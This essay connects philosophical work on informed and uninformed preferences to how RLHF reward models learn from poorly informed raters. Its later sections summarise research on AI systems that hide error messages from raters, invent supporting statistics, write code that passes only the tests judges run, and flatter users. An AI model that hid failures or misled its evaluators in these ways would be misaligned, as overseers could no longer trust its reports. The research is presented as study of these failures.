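Fumagalli defends a position between counting people's actual preferences and requiring full information. He calls the preferences a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities "ideal preferences", and he considers theories based on them untenable. His "informed preferences" are those people can form using accurate information and careful judgement about their options and circumstances. Satisfying informed preferences can make a person better off even if the information is incomplete and the preferences are partly inconsistent. How much information is enough may vary with the person and the choice.

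This lets him concede most of what Velleman, Rosati, Loeb and Sobel said about full information. He answers five other objections, most from recent work by economists and philosophers of science.

One objection is that the theory assumes a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person, for which there is no psychological evidence. Fumagalli replies that an economist can identify preferences that meet conditions of information and consistency without supposing that any such agent produced them. His example is an approach developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who treat one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choices vary with irrelevant features of the situation, Bernheim and Rangel leave open which option is better unless some of the choices are demonstrable mistakes.

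Bernheim defines a choice as a mistake if the person pictured the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and would have chosen another option without this error. This definition fits someone who misreads a label better than it fits the rater, who may have had no information about the drug interaction to misread. By this definition alone, a consistent choice made in pure ignorance would not count as a mistake.

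Another objection is that nobody can reconstruct people's informed preferences reliably, since the same evidence often supports several reconstructions. Fumagalli answers that people are seldom inconsistent enough to make the task hopeless. Someone may make a few circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, while most of their other choices are consistent. Experiments suggest that people will revise circular choices when they notice them. Economists can also use eye-tracking to check whether a person looked at all the options, and factual questions to check whether the person understood them. Where the evidence doesn't support a single answer, it may still support a range. If the price someone would pay for a thing changes with how the seller describes it, an economist can report the lowest and highest prices.

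These methods are realistic and much closer to local correction than to imagining an all-knowing self. They work best where the facts are simple enough to test people on. A quiz can easily show whether a rater knew about an interaction between two medicines, but not whether Elena had properly understood the death of a pig.

A more basic objection is that something does not become good for a person just because they would prefer it when informed. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson suggest treating people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them, but only when they are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so. Fumagalli responds that these conditions are often not met, and that it is hard to tell when preferences are good evidence without a theory of what they are evidence for. He adds that contested cases are a problem for every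 theory of welfare.

His positive argument is that people tend to gain more from satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences than from satisfying ill-informed and inconsistent ones. This is plausible, and a good reason to prefer the rater's informed choice. But Hausman and McPherson could accept it too, because we would expect the same result if informed preferences were merely better evidence of what is good for people. It doesn't show that being well off consists in satisfying them.

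The two other objections are about method. Critics say that economists use the word "preference" in several conflicting senses, and that they should replace preferences with something more basic, such as desires. Fumagalli thinks different senses can suit different purposes. He also notes that desire theorists disagree among themselves about whether to count actual, informed or ideal desires, so replacing preferences with desires would bring back the same dispute.

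He separates this from the complaint that relying on informed preferences leads to unjustified paternalism, which he discusses in another article. The doctor can conclude from a theory of welfare that the woman would be better off without the tablets, but still has to decide what to do if she asks for them.

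## When an uninformed preference should still count: autonomy

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Mill thought that if there is no time to warn the man, anyone who sees him may seize him and turn him back. He loses no real liberty, Mill argued, because liberty means doing what one wants, and he "does not desire to fall into the river". If there is time, a warning is enough, and if he still wants to cross once he knows the bridge might give way, he may take the risk. By the same reasoning, a doctor whose patient expects too much of a course of tablets should correct her and then let her decide.

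There are two reasons to respect a person's choice. It probably serves their good, since most people know their own needs better than a stranger does, and it is theirs to make, whether or not they make it well. Ignorance weakens the first reason, because someone who doesn't know that a bridge's planks are rotten is a poor judge of whether to cross it. It is less obvious that ignorance weakens the second.

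Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, divides autonomy into two values, sovereignty and nonalienation. A person has sovereignty over a matter if they have the final say on it, and nonalienation if their own deep commitments determine what happens. The two usually go together, but stopping a weak-willed person from acting on an impulse can bring their life closer to their commitments while taking away their final say. Seizing the man at the bridge does the same, since he is presumably committed to staying alive. Enoch also thinks an autonomous life is better for the person living it, other things being equal. If so, even an observer who cares only about the man's good has to count his loss of control as bad for him.

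### Respect for choices and for preferences

In *Respect for what?*, the philosopher Kalle Grill argues that people's choices and preferences both deserve respect. He thinks we are partly our acting selves, and that we rightly take some responsibility even for blameless mistakes. For example, someone who breaks a badly placed vase should help pick up the pieces. He thinks we are also partly the inner evaluators who rank one thing above another, and that those rankings matter even when we fail to act on them.

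Grill imagines that he is a vegetarian who picks up a beef wrap by mistake in a cafeteria. A colleague has good reason to intervene, but Grill thinks it would still be somewhat disrespectful to replace the wrap on his tray with a hummus one. To isolate the disrespect, he then imagines choosing between two hummus wraps without caring which he gets. Swapping them wouldn't harm him or frustrate any preference between them, but it still seems disrespectful. This doesn't settle whether the disrespect lies in overriding his choice, because swapping the wrap would be just as rude if a waiter had handed it to him and he had chosen nothing.

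Grill proposes counting all the preferences that bear on a situation, each by its intensity, which he measures by what the person would sacrifice to satisfy it. If someone would pay $5 to eat his cake and $7 to keep it, he has an overall preference for keeping it, with a strength of $2. Mill's man at the bridge wants to cross, but he also wants to stay out of the river, and he has many other wishes that depend on his staying alive. Taken together, his actual preferences favour turning him back, so nobody has to work out what he would want if informed.

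Grill departs from Mill in adding that this would still be true if the man heard a warning and decided to cross anyway. Grill thinks respect for the informed man's preferences is a reason to stop him, while respect for his choice is a reason to let him cross. He gives no formula for balancing the two reasons and doubts that there is one.

In another version of the case, a desperate man believes that crossing the bridge is the only way to save his family, but in fact nothing can save them. Suppose his wish to save them has strength 10 and his wish to live has strength 8. His actual preferences favour crossing, but it seems callous to let him die for nothing. Grill therefore gives extra weight to what he calls true preferences. These are the actual preferences left after we remove as few as possible, and the weakest possible, so that the rest could all be satisfied together in the world as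 it is. We remove the man's wish to save his family because nothing can satisfy it, and his wish to live then prevails.

Grill's filter is more cautious than Hare's rule. It only removes preferences and never adds ones that people would form if they learned something new. It also keeps some preferences that rest on mistakes. A man who wants to stay indoors because of an imaginary storm can do so, and his preference passes. But the filter removes the rater's preference for the confident answer about the drug dose, because it conflicts with the rater's own stronger wish for the patient to be safe.

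### Wanting to decide for oneself

Hare made no exception for choices that are a person's own to make. An exception might be justified in four kinds of case: when the person wants their own choice to decide the matter, when they have chosen not to know the relevant fact, when the preference expresses an ideal that no fact would change, and when learning the fact would change who they are.

Nearly everyone wants to choose their own food, home and spouse. If wanting to decide for oneself were enough to restore full weight to an uninformed preference, the rule for discounting such preferences would hardly ever apply.

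But the wish has limited strength. Grill accepts that some people are so committed to self-reliance that they would object to interference even in great danger, but he thinks most people care much less. The wish is also about who decides, so telling the person the relevant fact does not frustrate it. Suppose a woman's wish to choose for herself has strength 4, correcting her choice would bring her a gain of 6, and telling her the fact would bring her a loss of 1 in time and annoyance.

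| What an observer does | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides her without explaining | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Tells her and lets her decide | 6 | 1 | +5 |

Her wish to choose reduces the benefit of overriding her but doesn't cancel it. If the wish had strength 7, overriding her would do more harm than good, but informing her would still score +5. So the exception is usually a reason to inform people rather than to leave them mistaken.

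The +5 assumes that she will believe what she is told. If she believes it with probability p, telling her is worth 6p − 1 on average. Overriding her scores better than telling her when p is below one half, and leaving her alone scores better than telling her when p is below one sixth. These scores include only her own good, so someone who thinks the choice is simply hers will object to overriding her even when it scores best.

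Her wish to decide also doesn't make her mistaken preference a better guide to what is good for her. The wish counts at 4 whichever option she picks, and her mistaken preference can still count for nothing. Raters have an even weaker claim under this exception. A rater may like having their choices govern an AI system, but those choices affect strangers who will ask the system about their medicines.

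### Choosing not to know

Telling people the facts has a real downside when they have decided not to hear them. Ingrid's father had Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable disease of the brain, and she has declined the genetic test for it. She wants to start ten years of training as a surgeon. Her identical twin took the test and carries the mutation, so the twin knows that Ingrid carries it too. If Ingrid knew, she would skip the training and travel while she is well. Her preference for the training is therefore uninformed, but she chose not to know the fact that would change it.

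The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel call a conscious decision not to seek or use information "deliberate ignorance". It is not rare. For example, most people at risk of Huntington's disease do not take the test for it.

Suppose that knowing would bring Ingrid a gain of 6, as in the table, but that she wants not to know with strength 8. Telling her would then score 6 − 8 − 1 = −3, so her sister should keep quiet. But suppose her sister secretly wrecked the application to medical school. The same method would count the gain of 6 and subtract only 4 for overriding Ingrid's wish to choose, which gives +2, though hardly anyone would think it right.

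The 6 is the wrong measure of Ingrid's life because it is based on the preferences she would have if she knew the test result. When she declined the test, she chose to live by the preferences she has without knowing. An observer who replaces those preferences with informed ones undoes that choice, even if she never finds out. This is the clearest case for giving an uninformed preference full weight.

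The decision to remain ignorant of relevant information can itself be autonomous. If it couldn't be, as the philosopher Jason Hanna points out, nobody could ever voluntarily choose not to inform themselves. The bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes disagrees. She thinks that people who make this choice leave what happens to chance and follow "a path without autonomy" (quoted in Taylor, 2024, *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*).

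A wish not to know can also rest on a mistake. A study in *The Economic Journal*, summarised by the University of Zurich in *The Comfort of Not Knowing*, found that people avoid distressing information less when they feel their actions can make a difference. If Ingrid declined the test because nothing could be done, and doctors then found an effective treatment, her sister could tell her about the treatment without revealing the result, so that Ingrid could decide again whether she wants to know. The exception also covers only what she knowingly turned down. Someone who throws away an unopened letter, thinking it is a bill, has not chosen to be ignorant of the medical result inside.

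### Ideals that no fact would shift

Some preferences look uninformed to people who don't share the ideal behind them. For example, Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe the Bible prohibits them. If a Witness would refuse whatever the facts turned out to be, the refusal is not uninformed, and it would pass Hare's test without an exception.

In practice, ideals often come with factual beliefs. Grill considers an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs surgery. Many Witnesses carry cards refusing transfusions, and Grill counts signing such a card as a choice that deserves respect. But he observes that many also expect to live for ever in a paradise on earth. He thinks nothing can satisfy their preference for this future, so it is not a true preference. Suppose the Witness wants the paradise with strength 10, to keep her place among her fellow believers with strength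 4, and to recover with strength 7. Her actual preferences favour refusing blood by 14 to 7, but without her preference for the paradise, they favour the transfusion by 7 to 4.

Grill concludes that there is some reason to give the Witness blood against her choice. He doesn't claim that this reason always wins, and he thinks a strong alignment between choice and actual preference usually counts against challenging a Witness's faith. But his method requires a doctor to decide that a patient's religious hope is false and exclude it from her reasons, and a doctor with a different faith would exclude different hopes. It would be safer to ask the patient, while she can answer, whether she would still refuse if she came to doubt the promise of paradise. Her answer would show how much her refusal depends on a prediction about the future.

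Observers can easily mistake differences in ideals or interests for ignorance. The economists Markus Dertwinkel-Kalt and Max Grossmann tested this with 2,668 property owners in Germany, where a 2023 law requires people to phase out fossil-fuel heating. They gave some owners detailed information about the law's costs, requirements and timetable. These owners learned a good deal, but their average support for the law hardly changed, with an estimated effect of −0.02 standard deviations (90% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.06). Owners' existing environmental preferences were a better predictor of their responses. The average could conceal shifts in opposite directions, but the result does not support the idea that opponents would have backed the law if they had known more.

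### Facts that change the person who learns them

Tomas wants to take over his parents' hill farm. He could learn what city life is like only by living there, and four years in a city would make him find the farm dull. It isn't clear why that later preference should replace his current one, even though it would be informed, because it would belong to someone he has not become, with different friends and tastes. The same doubt arose about the woman who would be glad of a child once she had one.

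This exception has to be narrow, because almost any serious news changes people to some extent. If Tomas learned that the farm was deep in debt, he might be shaken for months, but he would reject it for reasons he already has, such as wanting to support a family, so his present preference for the farm should count for less. The exception applies when learning a fact would change his preference only by giving him new values. Even then, it doesn't justify hiding anything from him. His parents can describe the city and encourage him to visit, but they shouldn't sell the farm on the grounds that living in the city would have changed his values.

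### Whether a mistaken choice is autonomous

Grill thinks that even a choice made by pure mistake gives other people some reason to respect it. The philosopher Mikhail Valdman thinks that only autonomous preferences deserve respect. If Valdman is right, an uninformed preference deserves respect only if someone who is mistaken about an important fact can still choose autonomously.

Many bioethicists think an uninformed choice isn't autonomous, which is why they justify informed consent by appeal to autonomy. Taylor explains their view with an example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis that once belonged to Stalin. Courtney is unwilling to store dictators' possessions, so the skis' history is what philosophers call a deal-breaker, meaning she would have refused had she known it. If Candace hides the history, Courtney's agreement doesn't seem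 autonomous. Courtney's state of mind would be the same if Candace didn't know the history either, so it is natural to conclude that her agreement would be no more autonomous in that case.

Taylor rejects this conclusion. He compares three cases in which a doctor prescribes a blood pressure drug with sexual side effects to a man who won't take any drug that has them. The first doctor lies about the side effects to get him to take it. The second believes there are none. The third knows about them but gives him an incomplete list out of laziness, and doesn't care what he decides. The patient has the same false belief each time, but Taylor thinks only the liar compromises his autonomy, because only the liar is trying to control his decision.

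Taylor gives two further arguments. One concerns Seamus, a Scot who knows raccoons only from cartoons, thinks they are the size of chipmunks, and calls the police when he meets a normal one. His belief is false because of the size of raccoons, and Taylor thinks facts about raccoons can't settle whether Seamus directed his own action. But Taylor allows facts outside a person to affect their autonomy if those facts essentially involve the person's mental states, as the lying doctor's intentions do. A mismatch between Seamus's belief and the animal in front of him also involves his mental state, so Taylor needs a further reason to exclude it.

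The other argument is that the existence of a better option can be a deal-breaker. Someone who agrees to date Jill, not knowing that Jack is available and that they would prefer him, would then lack autonomy, as would almost everyone who has ever missed a better offer. Defenders of the usual view could avoid this conclusion by counting only facts about the chosen option as deal-breakers, as Taylor does for consent.

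Taylor thinks that false belief can undermine consent even where it leaves autonomy intact. He describes a woman whose religion forbids deliberately cutting human skin. She agrees to a lung biopsy, believing that it involves only a tube down the throat. She made the decision herself, but she did not consent to an incision, and she would be right to say so when she woke. Consent depends on certain things being true, and the attempt to consent fails if they aren't. Ignorance of a better alternative doesn't have this effect, so the person dating Jill has consented to dating her.

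This distinction is useful whatever one thinks of the raccoon example. If a patient demands a dosage figure without knowing about a drug interaction, the demand is still her own, and that may be a reason to take it seriously. But whoever gives her the figure can't claim that she accepted the risk of the interaction, because she didn't know about it.

### Preferences that adapt to what is available

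The philosopher Jon Elster coined the term "adaptive preferences" and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. If the fox persuades himself that the grapes are sour, he has a false belief that tasting one would correct. Other adaptive preferences involve no factual mistake. Enoch describes a teenager who longs to be a composer, realises she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy even to a successful career in music.

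Enoch counts a preference as adaptive only if the person ranks the same options differently because one of them is out of reach, though nothing has made it less desirable. If the teenager settles for philosophy but would still rather compose, she has merely taken her second choice. If she learns that composers have miserable private lives, she has an ordinary reason to change her mind.

These distinctions matter when an outsider wants to correct somebody's preference. Mill discussed Mormon women who agreed to polygamous marriages. Such a woman's preference is uninformed if she has false beliefs about her alternatives. She might instead know that equality isn't available to her, and prefer the marriage only to remaining single in her community. Taking the marriage away without improving her other options would then, as Enoch says, add insult to injury. Or she might prefer it even to an equal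 marriage in a fairer society, because she was brought up to want no more. Only this last preference is adaptive in Enoch's sense, and information alone may not change it.

Enoch finds adaptive preferences somewhat irrational because a person forms them in response to the pain of wanting something, not the merits of the thing itself. This is a little like believing that the number of stars is even because somebody will pay you to believe it. But forming such preferences can be sensible, and under oppression it can be a way to survive, so he doesn't conclude that they lack autonomy.

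Enoch himself asks where the preference came from. He considers a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She still has the last word on what she eats, so her sovereignty is intact. She may also endorse her preference without reservation, which would satisfy Frankfurt's account. Enoch thinks such complete endorsement shows how deep the oppression goes. On his view, adaptive preferences have an autonomy deficit when injustice has shaped them. Satisfying them does less for the person's well-being, and there is less reason not to interfere. The teenager's preference has no such deficit if her modest talent is the only thing standing in her way.

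Enoch's test explains why the two cases feel different, but it is harder to apply than a test for ignorance. An observer can tell the man at the bridge about the planks and see what he does. To apply Enoch's test, the observer has to know what caused a preference and whether the cause was unjust. Enoch admits that finding this out may be nearly impossible, and that the inquiry itself may be morally unacceptable. Refusing to believe a woman who insists that she knows what she wants also attacks her sovereignty.

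### When people override others' choices

Experiments suggest that most people share Mill's view of the bridge. In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) paired choosers with "choice architects". The chooser could take €15 for certain or enter a lottery worth €16 on average. The architect knew the odds and could either let the chooser decide or impose one of the options. The architect's own pay didn't depend on the outcome.

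Grossmann varied how much the choosers knew. In one experiment, they watched the lottery run a certain number of times before they chose. In the other, they knew either the exact odds or nothing about them. Across both experiments, full knowledge reduced the rate of intervention by more than 60% in relative terms. If 50 architects in 100 would overrule an ignorant chooser, fewer than 20 would overrule a fully informed one.

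A simple model helps to explain why ignorance invites interference. Grossmann assumes that architects care partly about what the chooser would want if informed and partly about what they themselves prefer:

score = φ × architect's preference + (1 − φ) × chooser's informed preference

Each preference counts as 1 if the outcome satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. Grossmann estimates φ, the weight architects give to their own preference, at about one third. Suppose an architect who prefers the safe €15 to the lottery is responsible for 100 choosers, of whom 60 would also prefer the €15 if informed. If the choosers stay uninformed, 10 of these 60 will choose the lottery by mistake, and 20 of the other 40 will take the €15 by mistake.

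| What the architect does | Total score |
|---|---|
| Imposes the safe €15 on everyone | 73 |
| Leaves uninformed choosers free | 70 |
| Leaves informed choosers free | 87 |

The architect does better to impose the safe money than to let uninformed people choose, but better still to inform them. In the second experiment, architects could decide what information to send to choosers, and about 80% informed them. Architects who imposed an option were 29.7 percentage points less likely to inform choosers. Architects were also 13.4 points less likely to inform choosers when they believed that the choosers' mistakes would favour the architect's own preferred option. Grossmann found that about 3.3% of architects seemed to withhold information strategically to give themselves an excuse to intervene.

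People who try to act on others' informed preferences may also be swayed by their own. Grossmann told some architects what an uninformed chooser would have picked with full knowledge. The architects' own preferences influenced what they imposed about as much as this information did. They also favoured the safe option. When architect and chooser both preferred the safe money, the architect imposed it in 79.6% of cases, compared with only 52.2% for the lottery when both preferred that.

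These figures are provisional, because Grossmann now lists the study as an old working paper, with a new experiment in progress. The stakes were also small, and people might act differently if the chooser could be badly hurt. But *VoxEU Column on Paternalistic Preferences* (Urban 2025) describes a much larger experiment with a similar result. Björn Bartling and colleagues found that their 14,000 participants in the United States strongly supported giving people information and resisted taking away their freedom to choose.

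Being informed seems to win people more respect for their choices than having time to think does. In a later experiment, *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2026), Grossmann asked architects to cap the risk that other people could take in a high-stakes task. The architects set about the same cap for people who had to decide immediately as for people who had a day to think. When they could also impose a waiting period, they did so without relaxing the cap.

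## What an AI can learn from poorly informed raters

Grossmann's architects knew how much each chooser understood about the lottery, but a developer who trains an AI on thousands of raters' choices seldom knows how much each rater understood. The reward model's scores then have to come only from which answers the raters picked.

### How choices become scores

Reward models commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, written r, and uses the scores of two answers to predict how often raters will prefer the first:

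P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted choice depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. When the gap is 0, raters are equally likely to choose either answer. When answer A scores 1 point higher, they choose it 73% of the time, and when it scores 3 points higher, they choose it 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the real ones. For a single pair of answers, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses.

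Suppose that 100 raters compare the two answers about the drug dose. Seventy of them don't know about the dangerous interaction, and they choose the confident answer 90% of the time. The other 30 know about it and choose the confident answer only 10% of the time. The confident answer gets 63 votes from the uninformed raters and 3 from the informed ones, so it wins 66% of the comparisons. Since ln(66/34) is about 0.66, the reward model scores the confident answer about 0.66 higher than the cautious one. (It is a coincidence that the two figures match.)

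| Uninformed raters in 100 | Wins for the confident answer | Its lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −2.20 |
| 30 | 34% | −0.66 |
| 50 | 50% | 0 |
| 70 | 66% | +0.66 |
| 100 | 90% | +2.20 |

Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not help. With 100,000 raters, the confident answer would still win 66% of the time, and the developer would only be more certain of that figure. Ignorance can reverse which of two answers raters prefer, because people who lack the same fact tend to err in the same direction. Occasional careless slips would only narrow the gap between the answers, because a careless rater is as likely to favour one as the other.

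### Raters who see only part of the work

The raters in this example can read both answers in full but lack a fact about medicine. Raters may also lack facts about what the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) changes the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for this. In its version, raters respond to how good they expect each result to be, given what they can see and what they believe about the rest, rather than to how good it really is, as in the usual version.

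The change also fits the drug case. Suppose all 100 raters agree that the confident answer is better by 3.3 points if the medicines don't interact and worse by 2.2 points if they do. An uninformed rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of an interaction expects the confident answer to be better by 0.8 × 3.3 − 0.2 × 2.2 = 2.2 points, so they choose it 90% of the time. An informed rater is certain that the medicines interact, so they consider the confident answer worse by 2.2 points and choose it 10% of the time. Both groups want the same thing from an answer and differ only in how likely they think an interaction is.

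Lang and colleagues describe an AI that installs software while a rater reads the log. The AI can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the AI may not have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer this log to one that reports a failure, so training teaches the AI to hide its errors. A rater can also be too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If raters assume that no message means the AI did nothing, the AI learns to print long reports that they would rather not read.

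Lang and colleagues call the first result "deceptive inflation", where the AI scores better than some alternative partly by making raters overestimate its work more. They call the second "overjustification", where the AI corrects raters' low opinion of its work but does worse work as a result. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's progress and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

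Lang and colleagues proved that, when what raters see depends in a fixed way on what the AI does, an AI that looks best to raters but isn't the best must show at least one of these two faults compared with the AI that is best. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who follow the formula exactly. The researchers consider this optimistic, since they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

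### Raters who run out of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in real people. They trained two small language models with RLHF, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and had people judge work each model produced before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer against a passage of several thousand words. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

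People approved of the trained models' work more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly any more accurate. They also approved a larger share of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model built from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
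| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges tried just as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Among other things, the trained models invented supporting statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a judge would think to run.

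Wen and colleagues' paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that serious bugs might explain much of the result. They report in their full account on ICLR Blogposts that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not distinguish a correct answer from a plausible one. The language model in training received only the start of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question.

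Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with the full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

These findings weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but people did approve more wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues trained. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that training an AI on human approval gives it an incentive to mislead.

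The bug is good evidence about uninformed raters. A reward model without the passage is like a rater who has never heard of the drug interaction, because both can reward an answer only for sounding right. When the reward model had the passage, training for a higher score also made the answers more accurate.

### Answers that sound sure of themselves

A rater who can't check a fact may judge by tone instead. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by giving several language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure of the topic. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. For each type of error, the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

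Crowdworkers missed some factual errors in all the answers, but they missed more in the assertive ones. They made the opposite mistake with the unsure answers, reporting more factual errors than in ordinary answers although the researchers had found fewer. Raters comparing the two answers about the drug dose may therefore both overlook the error in the assertive one and suspect the cautious one of errors it doesn't contain.

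Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. This doesn't prove that the tone raised the scores, because good answers may also sound surer. The researchers counted errors themselves while testing their own hypothesis, so their counts may be biased. In a separate test on 900 answers, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals to answer, which are much easier to spot.

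The language models in these tests are long out of date, but the bias comes from the readers, and newer models can write at least as confidently. Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence, mainly from one model, Llama 2, that training on ratings makes an AI more assertive. An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the user, even when it is inaccurate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which preference data can tilt the reward towards agreement and change a model's behaviour, and warns that uncritical agreement can reinforce people's unsafe beliefs.

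### Mistakes that the usual test misses

Developers commonly test a reward model by checking how well it predicts rater choices left out of its training. This test can't detect a mistake that most raters share. In the 100-rater example, a reward model that favours the confident answer predicts 66% of the choices correctly. One that favoured the cautious answer, as the informed raters do, would predict only 34% and look defective.

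The test is weak even at detecting random errors. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) took a widely used set of human preferences, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of the pairs, and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the pairs reduced the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap in score between better and worse answers was more sensitive. It halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the pairs for a small model, or 33% for a larger one.

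It also mattered which pairs Wu swapped. Swapping the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed what the reward model could learn, while swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left most of it intact. Mistakes due to ignorance also follow a pattern, clustering in questions that need special knowledge. If 2% of the comparisons in a dataset concern drug doses and raters get 66% of those wrong, those mistakes add only about 1.3 percentage points to the overall error rate, so a developer who looks only at that rate would see nothing unusual.

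Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the training pairs were random swaps, the chosen answers were no better than answers picked at random, but their scores still rose as the number of candidates grew. Wu judged quality with a reward model trained on the original data, so this check would also have missed any mistakes that the original raters shared.

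### Ignorance or different values

The confident answer could have the same lead of 0.66 if all 100 raters knew about the interaction and 70 of them usually chose that answer because they like brisk prose. The developer serves the 70 by favouring the cautious answer if they don't know about the interaction, but goes against what they want if they know the risk and don't mind it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that we can't settle questions like this from behaviour alone. They treat behaviour as the result of a person's values and a "planner", which turns those values into choices and contains all the person's errors. Any set of values fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The first three rows of this table apply their constructions to a rater who picks the confident answer, and the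 last row describes what happened in the drug case.

| What the rater values | How the rater chooses | What would serve the rater |
|---|---|---|
| The confident answer | Picks what they value most | The confident answer |
| The cautious answer | Picks what they value least | The cautious answer |
| Neither | Picks the confident answer regardless | Either |
| Whichever answer is safe | Picks the one they wrongly think is safe | The cautious answer |

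More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what the rater would do in every situation, including after being told about the interaction. If the rater then switches to the cautious answer, the natural explanation is that they first chose out of ignorance, but a rater who wanted patients to come to harm and always chose the opposite of what they wanted would also switch.

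Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out this second explanation, even though nobody would take it seriously. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. An explanation on which people always want exactly what they choose is hardly longer than a description of the choices. A sensible explanation is longer because it has to describe both the person's values and their particular mistakes. Reversing both the values and the planner adds very little length. The argument depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation takes a single character, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it holds for any reasonable language.

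They conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's values or errors that don't come from observation. People make these assumptions all the time. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions concern how people would like others to idealise their preferences, for instance by removing their unconscious prejudices, so higher-order preferences could supply some of the information that observation can't. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of normative assumptions would be far too long to write by hand.

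The developer could also ask raters to explain their choices, but people's explanations can be unreliable. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and then justified their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants didn't report 91% of these switches. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the switch, they praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer itself a planet. Some justifications still matched the original choice, so people's reasons have some value. But a rater who says "I chose it because it was safe" may have thought of safety only when asked.

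### What added assumptions make possible

In the drug example, it helps a great deal to know what the raters believe. Let x be how much better the confident answer is, in a rater's eyes, if the medicines don't interact, and let y be how much better it is if they do. The uninformed raters' choices tell the developer that they expect a difference of 2.2. If the developer also knows that they put the chance of an interaction at 20%, then:

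0.8x + 0.2y = 2.2

Solutions include x = 3.3 and y = −2.2, for somebody who cares a lot about the interaction, and x = 2.2 and y = 2.2, for somebody who doesn't care about it at all. So even a developer who knew exactly what the uninformed raters believe couldn't tell from their choices what they value. The informed raters' choices show that y is −2.2 for them. If the developer assumes that both groups have the same values, x must be 3.3, and the uninformed raters would choose the cautious answer if they knew what the informed raters know.

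Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this. A learning system that knows what raters believe can infer some aspects of their values from their choices, but others remain ambiguous, depending on which situations the raters can't tell apart. They tested such a system on four versions of the software example, with simulated raters. Ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour in all four, and training that allowed for the raters' beliefs produced the best behaviour in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that the ambiguity would remain. They also proved that, where no ambiguity remains, a small error about the raters' beliefs causes only a small error about their values. However, it is hard to find out what real raters believe.

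Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann summarise, tried to infer people's preferences and errors together. They assumed that people make particular kinds of error, such as planning only a short way ahead, and used Bayesian inference to find the combination of preferences and errors that best explained people's behaviour. If a method assumes that all errors are random, a mistake that a person makes repeatedly can look like something they want.

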